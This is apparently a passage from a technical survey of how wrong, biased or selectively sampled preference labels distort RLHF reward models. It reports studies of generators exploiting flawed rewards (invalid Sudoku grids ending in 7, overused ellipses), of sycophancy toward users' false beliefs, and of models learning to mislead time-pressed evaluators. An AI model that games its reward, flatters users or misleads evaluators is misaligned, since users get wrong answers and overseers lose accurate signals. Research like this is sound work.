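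Wu compared two ways of reversing 30% of the labels. Reversing the labels on pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest gaps left it mostly intact. Wu's explanation is that close pairs contribute most to learning. This is hard to reconcile with the loss function, under which reversing a clear pair affects the scores more strongly than reversing a close one, so the reason remains uncertain. The experiment does show that the overall share of reversed labels is a poor guide to the damage.

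*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) made the chance of a label being flipped depend on features such as length and found that accuracy fell sharply as flips became more frequent. Methods designed for a uniform flip rate were only moderately resilient.

In a small dataset, random errors can also make a reward model penalize a valuable feature. Suppose that a rare but valuable feature distinguishes the responses in only five pairs and that 30% of labels are wrong. There is a 16% chance that most of those five labels are wrong. With 50 such pairs, the chance is well under 1%. A dataset contains many rare features, so the model will probably learn the wrong sign for some of them. Labeling new pairs can reveal these errors, because a chance reversal rarely repeats.

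More data helps less than the formula predicts if the new pairs are poor in other ways. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a smaller starting set barely improved performance, while adding curated pairs improved it steadily. Curation changes more than the error rate, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of wrong labels.

The derivation also assumes that the reward model averages over many similar pairs. A large model that sees the data repeatedly can instead memorise each pair's label from incidental wording, even when the label is wrong. But larger models don't always do worse. Wu's larger model tolerated more flipped labels than the smaller one, though both saw the data only once. A developer can test for memorisation by flipping a known 1% of training labels and checking whether the model starts to predict the flipped labels on later passes.

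### How many public labels are wrong

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) estimates error rates in five public datasets using Cleanlab, a tool that flags a label when a trained model's predictions contradict it with enough confidence.

| Dataset | Source of labels | Examples | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and language model | 118,251 | 1.4% |
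| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Language model | 97,816 | 6.1% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 39.0% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.8% |

These are counts of suspicious labels, and no expert checked them. The two highest figures may be especially unreliable. The count for HH-RLHF is exactly twice its 160,800 training pairs, which suggests that the tool evaluated each response separately. The labels only compare the two responses in a pair, so a model given one response at a time will contradict many correct labels. The low figures don't prove that the data is clean, because if annotators all make the same mistake, the model learns it and flags nothing.

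*RLTHF* (2025) found a different figure for HH-RLHF, where its reward model contradicted 25% of the labels. The model also contradicted 20% of the labels in TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. The researchers reversed all of those labels and trained policies with DPO on the original and reversed versions of each dataset. On both datasets, policies improved more with the reversed labels, which suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they made wrong.

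Agreement between annotators gives another rough estimate of the error rate. If every pair had one right answer and all annotators erred independently at rate $e$, two of them would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. The 63% to 77% agreement in early projects would then imply error rates of about 25% to 13%. But this calculation counts every difference of taste as a mistake.

### Error or honest disagreement

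*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) classifies disagreement between annotators as noise if it comes from lapses of attention, unclear guidelines or administrative mistakes, and as signal if they must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Better instructions can reduce the noise, but disagreement from differing beliefs and experience remains however careful everyone is.

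Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets with several labels for each pair of responses. Leaving aside slight preferences, annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. The researchers read samples of these pairs and recorded the causes of disagreement, often several for one pair. Differences in length contributed to disagreement in 38% of the MultiPref sample and 44% of the HelpSteer2 sample. For example, when asked to compare answers about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, some annotators preferred the 356-word answer and others the 53-word one. Unclear prompts contributed in about a fifth of cases. Errors in the responses, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, contributed in 14% of MultiPref cases and 24% of HelpSteer2 cases.

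In a different task, where workers named the unstated logical relation between two pieces of text, ambiguity also accounted for more of the differences between labels than mistakes did. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 100 items labelled by the same three workers and attributed 31% of the differences to inherent ambiguity and 11% to annotation error.

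The two kinds of disagreement can produce identical data. A 74% preference in the labels may come from a true 90% preference with 20% of labels flipped, or from a population in which 26% of people prefer the other response. Restoring the gap to 2.20 is right in the first case, but in the second it exaggerates the majority's preference. Majority voting also exaggerates it, since it records a 3–2 split as a plain win. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models were about as decisive on divisive pairs as on those where annotators agreed, even when the models were trained on every individual label.

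Asking annotators to justify their choices does not reliably reveal mistakes. Wu asked 50 people to compare responses and, on some trials, showed them the response they had rejected as if they had chosen it. They noticed only 9% of 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response. They saw only one response at this stage, so they might have noticed more if they had reviewed both side by side.

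### Correcting the loss

If the flip rate is known and uniform, a developer can undo its average effect. Let $\mathcal{L}(c,r)$ be the usual loss for the recorded label and $\mathcal{L}(r,c)$ the loss for the opposite label. Chowdhury and colleagues use

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}} = \frac{(1-e)\,\mathcal{L}(c,r) - e\,\mathcal{L}(r,c)}{1-2e}, \qquad e < \tfrac12.$$

With probability $1-e$ the label is correct and contributes this expression. Otherwise the label is flipped and contributes the same expression with the two losses swapped. On average, the terms for the wrong order cancel, leaving the loss on the correct label. The correction was developed for DPO, but it also works for reward models.

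The correction depends heavily on the value of $e$. Suppose the real flip rate is 10%, so a 90% preference appears as 82% in the labels, but the developer assumes a flip rate of 20%. Solving for the true preference gives $(0.82-0.2)/0.6$, or 103%. No finite reward gap can match that, so training keeps widening the gap. Memorisation causes a similar problem even when $e$ is right, because the corrected loss on a single pair falls without limit as the gap grows.

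Luo and colleagues flipped labels uniformly and gave the correction the exact flip rate, but it recovered only part of the lost performance. At 30% flips, it raised the win rate from 34.5% to 40.0%. Label smoothing, which adds the loss for the opposite label where the correction subtracts it, lowered the win rate to 29.9%. Their method, which gives less weight to labels that the policy contradicts, reached 55.1%. But a rival method did about as well even though it targeted wrong labels no more accurately than chance, and both methods beat ordinary DPO even without injected flips. Finding the wrong labels is therefore probably not the main reason for the gain.

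Real errors are rarely uniform. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) studied a related case, in which a program rewards mathematical answers that match a reference answer. The errors depended on the question, and corrections that assume independent errors brought no significant improvement. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the "incorrect" answers in an earlier study were correct, which had made training look more robust to noise than it was.

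### What repeated labels buy

With one label per pair, no method can reliably identify the wrong labels when the two true rewards are close. Luo and colleagues prove that if flipped and unflipped labels are equally likely, even someone who knows the true reward gap $d$ will misclassify a label with probability at least $1/(1+\exp(|d|))$, which is 27% for a gap of 1.

Taking a majority vote over several independent labels can reduce errors, but it helps least on pairs with the highest flip rates. At a flip rate of 20%, three labels leave 10% of the majorities wrong and five leave 6%. At 40%, five labels still leave 32% wrong, and at 60% they raise the error rate to 68%.

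For training, a fixed number of labels may be more useful on new pairs than on repeat labels of the same pairs. The information in a label is roughly proportional to $(1-2e)^2$, where $e$ is the flip rate. At a flip rate of 20%, this is 0.36 for a single label and 0.63 for a majority vote of three, or 0.21 per label. This comparison assumes that new pairs are plentiful and that errors are independent and uniform.

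Repeated labels are better used to measure errors. A team can have the same annotators relabel a random sample once they have had time to forget their first answers, and have other annotators label it too. If annotators contradict themselves on 10% of pairs with a clear answer, the formula for agreement implies a slip rate of about 5%. If different annotators disagree far more often than that, taste, skill or different readings of the task must account for much of the rest. Comparing results across kinds of pairs also shows whether errors are concentrated where answers are hard to check. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated that a labelled pair costs $0.10 to $0.70, so five labels on each of 1,000 pairs would cost $500 to $3,500.

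## Mistakes and preferences that annotators share

Systematic label errors create a reward gap between two responses where there should be none, whereas random errors shrink an existing gap. Annotators can share systematic errors because they all miss the same kind of mistake or all like something that adds nothing to the true reward.

### Why more labels do not help

Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, describe a shared preference by adding a bias to the Bradley-Terry model. Annotator $k$ prefers response $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability

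$$P_k(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(r^*(y_1) - r^*(y_2) + \theta_k(\delta_1 - \delta_2)\big),$$

where $r^*$ is the true reward, $\delta$ is 1 for a response with a certain attribute and 0 for one without, and $\theta_k$ is the annotator's bias towards the attribute. When both responses have the attribute, or neither does, the bias cancels. When only one has it, the bias counts as extra quality.

If every annotator has a bias of 0.2, the attribute wins 55% of otherwise even pairs. In a sample of 100 such pairs, chance would hide or reverse this preference about one time in six. In a sample of 10,000, the reward model would almost certainly learn an advantage close to 0.2. More labels of the same kind therefore make the estimate of the false advantage more precise but don't remove the advantage. Majority voting makes it larger. With five independent annotators per pair, the attribute wins 59%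 of the pairs, and the learned advantage rises to 0.38.

Ferrara and colleagues also prove that labels alone can't determine how much of the apparent advantage of responses with some attribute, such as length, is bias. For any reward and set of biases that fit the labels, adding 1 to the reward of every response with the attribute and subtracting 1 from every annotator's bias leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. The labels therefore fit equally well whether long answers are better or everyone overrates them. If the annotators have judged enough pairs in common, a team can use their labels to work out the differences between their biases. It can learn that one annotator likes long answers more than another does, but to learn whether both like them too much, it needs outside information, such as an answer key or judgements from people known to be unbiased.

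To test how a bias shared by annotators affects the trained policy, Ferrara and colleagues added signatures to the responses in UltraFeedback and had 60 simulated annotators label the pairs, with an average bias of about 1 towards women's names. The policy signed with a woman's name half the time before DPO and 96% of the time after it. The policy's use of names associated with Black Americans also rose, from 52% to 99%, even though a third of the simulated annotators leaned against those names while the rest favoured them.

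Group-DRO, a method designed for disagreement between annotators, undid at most 8% of the shift towards women's names, because annotators disagreed little about those names. The researchers' own method, which estimates the bias during training and keeps it out of the policy, undid about 90% or more, but only because they had specified which attribute to correct.

### Five hundred wrong Sudokus

Pang and colleagues built an extreme case of a shared mistake. They turned Sudoku into a text generation task in which the generator receives the first 36 to 80 of a grid's 81 numbers and writes the rest. They trained a reward model on one million completed grids, half labelled valid and half invalid. Of the grids labelled valid, 500 (0.05% of all the data) were actually invalid, and all 500 ended in 7.

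The reward model classified 99.3% of held-out grids correctly. The researchers then tested it on 1,000 new invalid grids ending in 7, and it classified all of them as valid. When they trained a generator against this reward, the average reward rose above 0.8, which would correspond to more than 80% valid grids if the reward model were accurate. Fewer than 15% of the generator's grids were valid at any point in training, and about 85% ended in 7.

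A second generator, trained to imitate the 500,000 grids labelled valid, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time. Its examples included the same 500 mistakes, but these made up only one in a thousand, and imitation did not encourage it to produce them more often than that. Training against a reward does, because the mistakes are rewarded as highly as correct grids and are much easier to produce.

The experiment also depends on no other grid in the data ending in 7. Every label on a grid with that ending was wrong, so no correct labels contradicted the mistake. If grids had ended in 7 as often as in any other digit, about 111,000 would have done so. The 500 errors would then have raised the share of those grids labelled valid from 50% to about 50.5%, and the reward model could have learned almost nothing from the last digit.

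The result applies to groups of examples that annotators mislabel almost without exception, such as answers on a rare subject that none of them understands, so the 0.05% is not a general estimate of how much error a dataset can tolerate. An investigator who suspects that a feature misleads annotators should count the good and bad labels among examples that have it, since the error rate of the whole dataset can be tiny even when nearly all of these examples are mislabelled. Pang and colleagues also used very small models, labelled single grids rather than pairs, and chose the KL penalty that gave the highest reward, which made the failure more likely.

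### How a preference for agreement enters the reward

Annotators rarely mislabel every example of a kind. More often, they err more in one direction than the other, and Shapira and colleagues work out when this bias is enough to change the policy. They study sycophancy, which they define as endorsing a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Let $A(y)$ be 1 if an answer agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it.

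Their first step treats the reward as given. Because training reweights each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, the new rate of agreement is the starting policy's average of $A e^{\beta r}$ divided by its average of $e^{\beta r}$. Subtracting the old rate gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[A] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{base}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

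Agreement becomes more common exactly when the covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers tend to have larger weights than other answers. Under weak optimisation, as with any yes-or-no feature, the condition is that agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the others.

The second step asks what in the labels would produce that higher average. Comparing two agreeing answers doesn't show whether agreement is better than correction, and neither does comparing two corrections. Only mixed pairs, with one of each, can do so. Shapira and colleagues summarise them as

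$$B = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right],$$

where $y_1$ is a random agreeing answer, $y_0$ is a random correcting one, and $P$ is the share of annotators who prefer the first. If the Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the annotators' preferences exactly, $B$ equals the gap in average reward between agreeing and correcting answers.

Each prompt has its own $B$. Annotators may favour responses that agree with the user, whichever side the user takes, so balancing a dataset between two sides of a dispute does not remove this bias.

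It might seem that $B$ must be positive whenever most annotators prefer agreement, but this is not so, because $B$ averages log-odds rather than votes. For example, 90% of agreeing answers might each win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, while the remaining 10% endorse something dangerous and win only 1%. Annotators then prefer agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. The log-odds are 0.41 for the first group and −4.60 for the second, so

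$$B = 0.9 \times 0.41 - 0.1 \times 4.60 \approx -0.09,$$

and the learned reward is on average slightly higher for corrections.

This offers less protection than it seems to. If all corrections in the example have a reward of zero, at $\beta = 1$ the average of $e^{\beta r}$ is 1.35 for agreeing answers and 1 for corrections, so training still makes agreement more common. The dangerous answers nearly disappear, but the other 90% of agreeing answers increase by more than enough to replace them. Agreement becomes rarer only if $\beta$ is below about 0.1.

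Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model either. Annotators can prefer answer 1 to answer 2, answer 2 to answer 3, and answer 3 to answer 1, and no set of scores can reproduce those preferences. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which $B$ is 0.32 but the fitted reward is 0.07 lower for agreement. They prove that the sign of $B$ is still reliable if $B$ is large enough compared with the model's error on mixed pairs, so a small positive $B$ is only weak evidence that the fitted reward favors agreement.

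### How often reward models favour a false belief

Shapira and colleagues measured the gap by adding a user's opinion to factual questions from public tests. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user challenges the model's first answer and asks whether it is sure. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with a model instructed to support the user and 64 with a model instructed to be accurate and correct the user. They scored all 128 with public reward models trained on human comparisons.

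On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had a higher average reward than answers that corrected the user. The share was similar for three reward models of 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The correction got the higher reward on most prompts, so the models had not learned a general rule that agreement is good.

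The answers written under the two instructions probably differed in more than content. An answer written to support the user may also sound warmer or more certain, and the researchers did not control for tone or length. Some of the measured gap may therefore reflect a preference for an encouraging style. A few prompts also contain no false belief in any ordinary sense. In one, the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

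Shapira and colleagues then separated the prompts by the direction of the gap and applied best-of-N sampling to answers from a different policy. As $N$ grew, sycophancy increased on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others. The gap therefore predicted which way optimisation would push the policy. The researchers did not examine the human comparisons behind these reward models, so the experiment does not show whether the gap came from annotators.

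### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that would stop training from increasing sycophancy. Among all policies that endorse the false belief no more often than the starting policy, they choose the one closest, in KL divergence, to the policy that ordinary training would produce. Training reaches that policy if the reward on prompts with a false belief becomes

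$$r_{\text{corr}}(y) = r(y) - \lambda A(y), \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\},$$

where $m_1$ and $m_0$ are the averages of $e^{\beta r}$ among the starting policy's agreeing and correcting answers. If agreement simply adds 1 point to every answer, $\lambda$ is 1 and the penalty removes exactly that point. In the example with the dangerous answers, $\lambda$ is 0.30 at $\beta = 1$. The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer to a prompt, so it doesn't change how those answers rank among themselves.

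Calculating a separate $\lambda$ for each prompt would take a lot of computation and might not work for new prompts, so the paper also derives a single penalty for all prompts with a false belief. This penalty keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

Either version of the correction needs a way to detect both the false belief and agreement with it. Agreement can be hard to detect when an answer endorses a belief only by leaving out the evidence against it, and a policy trained against an unreliable detector may learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The correction also does not remove any sycophancy that the starting policy already had. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction in training, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under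 best-of-N sampling.

### People who label answers to their own prompts

Annotators may favour answers that agree with the user because they find agreement kinder, even when they know the user is wrong, or because they share the user's false belief and think the answer is correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second reason matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because the prompt expresses their own belief. They therefore expect these labels to produce more sycophantic rewards than labels from independent annotators, but they have not tested this.

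A direct test would be to have the people who wrote the prompts and a separate group label the same pairs. Even if the conjecture is right, using independent annotators would not remove the bias entirely, because they can still favour kindness and many of them will share a common misconception.

Existing preference data gives only indirect evidence. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three public datasets, including Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own prompts. Preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences were often in cases where agreement was appropriate. The size of the difference also varied with the dataset and how labels were collected. These results don't separate the effect of self-labelling from the effects of other differences between datasets.

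People seem to like agreement when they discuss their own affairs. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI system, then chose one to continue with. The sycophantic system received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were especially likely to say that it had understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. Choosing a system to keep talking to is a different task from judging an answer, so the result matters most for developers who treat users' choices as labels. OpenAI has linked that practice to an overly flattering version of ChatGPT.

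### Answers that take too long to check

When annotators can't check an answer, they might guess, which produces mostly random errors. But if they all use the same shortcut, they will err in the same direction.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured how well people judge difficult answers under time pressure. They hired 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to decide which of two answers to a question about a long passage was right. Each person also saw a model's choice and its argument. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people need well over ten minutes to read, but the evaluators had only three minutes. Although they earned twice as much for a correct judgement, they were wrong on 41% to 43% of the outputs from a model that had not yet had RLHF, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

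In the same study, ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. They were wrong 31% of the time about programs the model wrote before RLHF. In a pilot, they typically tried two or three simple inputs and avoided large numbers or long strings, so a program that failed only on harder inputs could easily pass.

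This shortcut shows up in the correlations. The students' judgements correlated at 0.63 with one another but only 0.49 with whether the program was actually correct. A crude rule that accepted any program passing the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59 with their judgements, so it predicted them better than actual correctness did. A reward model trained on such judgements would fit them better by learning the crude rule than by learning to recognise correct programs.

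Wen and colleagues also reported that RLHF made the models harder to judge, with the error rate for programs rising from 31% to 46%. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute this finding in their LessWrong post, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*. They attribute much of it to major bugs that made the training unrealistic, and they found no support for the original claims when they corrected one experiment, though they describe their own evidence as "not comprehensive". The error rates from before RLHF don't depend on the disputed training, and they still show that paid and motivated people often can't judge such answers in the time allowed.

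### Confident answers

*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. The researchers had five language models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, and used hidden instructions to make the tone cautious or authoritative. Crowdworkers, instructed to check facts with Wikipedia or Google, marked each response for several kinds of error. The researchers also carefully checked a sample of 300 responses themselves. The table shows the share of responses that each group marked as containing a factual error, excluding refusals.

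| Tone of the response | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No special instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found errors in authoritative responses about twice as often as in cautious ones, but the crowdworkers marked errors in authoritative responses less than a third as often. If every error they marked was real, the crowdworkers found more than half of the errors in cautious responses and about one in eleven in authoritative ones. This suggests that the annotators would have wrongly ranked the authoritative responses as more accurate.

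The cautious responses contained fewer true errors partly because they were shorter and made fewer claims. This does not explain why crowdworkers found a smaller share of the errors in authoritative responses. The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked their sample, and they acknowledge that their labels are not strictly unbiased. Complicated language did not have the same effect, as crowdworkers marked about as many factual errors in simple responses as in technical ones.

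A separate group rated the overall quality of the responses, and their ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the responses sounded. The correlation can't show whether assertiveness raised the ratings or good answers sounded more assertive. But in an earlier experiment with different responses, Hosking and colleagues found that factual errors lowered the overall rating much less than refusals did, as would be expected if annotators missed most of the errors.

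The annotators in that earlier experiment agreed reasonably well about factual errors, scoring 0.64 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement, so a team that relied on agreement to check its labels would have had little reason to doubt them.

Annotators also let their general impression of a response affect their judgement of particular faults. As an attention check, one study paired some responses with the wrong prompt. Crowdworkers rightly marked these responses as irrelevant, but they also marked more factual errors in them, even though they were told to judge facts regardless of the prompt. Asking for separate ratings of accuracy and style may therefore not make the ratings independent.

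### Length, formatting and familiar wording

In Hosking and colleagues' data, ratings rose with length until repetition became a problem. Ferrara and colleagues analysed a larger sample of 30,847 judgements by 227 people from MultiPref, a public dataset that identifies its annotators. They counted a response as long if it had at least one and a half times as many words as the one it was compared with. Long responses won by a log-odds of 0.99, or about 73% of the time. That figure combines bias with any real advantage of longer answers, and the researchers' own theorem shows that the labels can't be used to separate the two.

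Responses with Markdown formatting, such as headings and bullet points, won by almost exactly the same margin. DPO lengthened the answers of a model with 0.5 billion parameters from 289 to 385 tokens on average, but it increased the model's use of Markdown by less than the variation between training runs. Two features with the same advantage in the labels can change by very different amounts during training, so an investigator has to measure the policy as well as the labels.

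*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that people preferred longer responses, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 preferred the same features more strongly, and it also favoured emojis and hyperlinks, which people did not. These are associations in preference data, and some may arise because better models also use more formatting. A list can also make a response better for people who must read quickly.

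There is less evidence that annotators share a preference for familiar wording. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites research that attributes the uniform style of trained models partly to typicality bias, a tendency of human preference data to favour familiar text. If annotators choose the usual phrase over an equally good unusual one, training will make the policy's writing more predictable. But very improbable text is often defective, so some preference for familiar text is correct. Isolating the bias would require comparing equally good responses that differ in how predictable their wording is.

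### Tired annotators and the design of the task

Fatigue changes how people label, though it does not necessarily favour any feature of the text. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. At the start, each gave the same label about 1.4 or 1.5 times in a row on average, and by the sixth or seventh batch this had risen to between 1.7 and 1.9. Two of the three also had more runs of five or more identical labels from the fifth batch onwards, and agreement fell most steeply in those batches. The sample was small, and the annotators were not comparing responses.

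In preference labelling, the equivalent would be to keep clicking on the same side. If the software places the responses in random order, these clicks add random errors to the labels. But if one model's responses usually appear on the right, repeated clicks on the right favour that model and the features of its writing.

*HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) reports a 5.1% difference in favour of the second response. The annotators may have been more impressed by what they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. Randomising the order would have ruled out the explanation based on stronger models. Kaufmann and colleagues say that the order of the questions and the way a task describes the alternatives also influence people's choices.

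The wording and layout of a task affect everyone who does it, so they can easily produce shared errors. In an experiment reported in *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), people labelled tweets for hate speech and offensive language. They marked 40.0% of the tweets as offensive in one version of the task and 33.8% in another, although only the arrangement of the questions had changed. The paper also notes that questions about opinions are more sensitive to such changes than questions about facts. This is a concern for preference labels because many of them record opinions.

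Hosking and colleagues found a related effect in overall ratings, which depended more on specific errors when people had first checked the response for them. A checklist can therefore make annotators pay more attention to accuracy, but it can also make them neglect qualities it leaves out. An instruction such as "choose the more helpful answer" leaves each annotator to decide whether a friendly wrong answer counts as helpful. Annotators who decide this differently will disagree, but if they all favour the friendly answer, they will make the same error.

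Working conditions might have a similar effect. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* proposes that annotators under prolonged strain come to prefer responses that offer immediate comfort. It calculates what would follow if 20% of labels came from people in this state and if the strain made them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting response. For a pair that would otherwise be even, the overall preference becomes

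$$0.8 \times 0.50 + 0.2 \times 0.65 = 0.53.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this corresponds to a reward advantage of 0.12. At $\beta = 10$, it would multiply the odds of a comforting response by 3.3. If 10% of the policy's responses offered comfort before training, about 27% would afterwards.

The paper also considers annotators who work for the same employer and see the same distressing material. If their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within groups of 200, 1,000 annotators provide only as much information as 48 independent ones. The correlation does not change the 3-point shift but makes it harder to measure.

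The paper provides a framework for an audit, not a measurement. Its numbers are illustrative, and most of the evidence it cites about strain comes from content moderation, where workers screen violent or abusive material, rather than from preference labelling. A developer with annotator identities and timestamps could test the idea. If it is right, an annotator's preference for comforting responses should grow as they see more distressing material, and a policy trained on those preferences should differ from other policies most on prompts about distress or loneliness and hardly at all on neutral questions.

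## Which prompts and responses are chosen for labelling

A reward model can learn a false preference even when every label is correct, because the labels cover only the comparisons that someone chose to make. Suppose 80% of a strong model's answers are good and 90% contain lists, while 40% of a weak model's answers are good and 20% contain lists. Within each model, good and bad answers are equally likely to contain a list. A team pairs one answer from each model, and careful annotators always choose the better one.

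The strong model's answer is better in 48% of pairs (0.8 × 0.6) and the weak model's in 8% (0.2 × 0.4). Only the strong model's answer has a list in 72% of pairs, and only the weak model's in 2%. Among pairs that differ in both quality and list use, the answer with the list therefore wins

$$\frac{0.48\times 0.72 + 0.08\times 0.02}{0.56\times 0.74} = \frac{0.3472}{0.4144} \approx 84\%$$

of the time. If both answers come from the same model, the figure is 50%, whichever model it is. Lists win in the mixed pairs only because they indicate which model wrote the answer.

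The harm depends on how well the reward model can detect quality. If it always recognised the better answer, lists would add no information about the label. If it couldn't recognise quality at all, it would give lists an advantage of log(0.84/0.16), or about 1.6 points. Suppose instead that its estimate of which answer is better is right 70% of the time. When the estimate favours the plain answer, the odds that the list answer is better are 5.2 × (0.3/0.7) = 2.2, a probability of 69%, so the most accurate prediction still favours the list. The estimate would have to be right more than 84% of the time to outweigh a list. False preferences of this kind are therefore most dangerous where quality is hard to judge from the text, as with factual accuracy.

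### A reward that needed to check only one row

Pang and colleagues produced an extreme case with a second Sudoku experiment, in which every label was correct. They trained a reward model on 200,000 valid grids and 200,000 random invalid ones. In 99.9% of the invalid grids, the last nine digits, which form the bottom row, included a repeat. This is about the rate expected by chance, since nine random digits are all different with probability $9!/9^9$, or 0.09%. A rule that checked only the bottom row would therefore classify about 99.95% of the grids correctly. The reward model scored 99.9% on held-out grids.

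Early in training against this reward, 91% of the generator's outputs had no repeat in the last nine numbers (the bottom row), but 92.8% of those outputs were invalid. The reward model gave these invalid grids an average reward of 0.983, almost as high as the 0.999 it gave valid ones. Outputs with a repeat in the bottom row still received 0.670 on average, so the bottom row doesn't fully explain the high rewards.

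The choice of invalid grids probably caused the difference in results. In the earlier experiment with 500 wrong labels, 300,000 of the invalid grids were valid ones with two cells swapped, so a reward model had to check more than one row to reject them. Almost none of the random grids were this close to valid. Using them is like pairing good answers only with very bad ones in ordinary text.

### Ellipses in a translator

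Pang and colleagues found a similar problem with real annotations. Experts had marked up to five of the most serious errors in each of a collection of translations, and the researchers used these marks to train a reward model to predict whether each token (a word, word fragment or punctuation mark) was free of error. The experts had left 98.3% of ellipses unmarked. When the researchers trained a Chinese-English translator with this reward, more than three quarters of its translations came to contain ellipses, and the reward for each ellipsis stayed close to the maximum. The translator's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, never exceeded 21.0, compared with 23.1 for a translator trained only by imitation.

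It isn't clear that 98.3% is unusual. The paper gives no average for all tokens, and that average could also be high, since each translation had at most five marked errors. A 40-token translation with three wrong tokens is 92.5% error-free. If the overall average were 98%, ellipses would have almost no advantage over other tokens. In another run, the translator overused "conduct", writing that countries had "been able to conduct the evidence", although the experts had marked about 5% of the uses of that word as errors.

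Calculating the reward as the sum of the token scores may have contributed, because any extra token with a score near 1 raised the total and a translator can insert an ellipsis almost anywhere. Comparing the length of translations before and after training would test this explanation. Example selection still played a part, because the labelled translations came from competent systems and human translators and so contained few misplaced ellipses from which the reward model could learn that they were wrong.

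### The prompts

The choice of prompts determines which features of a response tend to be preferred, although a topic can't earn reward by itself, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. Suppose a team collects prompts mainly for safety, and the request is harmful in 90% of the pairs where one response refuses and the other complies. Correct labels then favour refusal in 90% of those pairs. A reward model that couldn't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would learn to score refusals higher by log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2 points. Real reward models can partly distinguish them, so the error should be worst for harmless requests that look dangerous, such as a question about storing bleach.

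In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) trained simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets and tested them on UltraFeedback, which consists of general requests. The models trained on HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, which emphasise safety, reached 74.0% and 74.8% accuracy. The one trained on SHP reached 78.4%, and the one trained on UltraFeedback itself reached 82.2%.

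SHP's result is surprising because the Cleanlab audit described earlier flagged nearly half of its labels. Pukdee and colleagues attribute it to *connectivity*, a measure of how well the training comparisons can distinguish candidate rewards that differ on the test responses. SHP had the highest connectivity, more than four times that of HH-RLHF. The four datasets also differ in their responses and annotators, and the test labels came from another reward model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the prompts.

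### Where the responses come from

Developers build datasets like the one in the two-model example. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) proposes that a model can learn from the difference between two responses even if both are weak. This led to a method that needs no annotator. It pairs a response from a large model with one from a smaller model of the same family, and records the large model's response as the better one. In the example, this would mislabel 14% of the pairs that differ in quality, since the weak model's response is better in 8 of every 56.

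Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a worthless feature predicts such labels. If the feature appears in a share $p_c$ of the responses from the chosen model and $p_r$ of those from the rejected model, a rule that looks only at the feature, and guesses when it can't decide, has accuracy

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

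For lists in the example, this is 85%. For quality, it is only 70%, so lists predict the label better than quality does.

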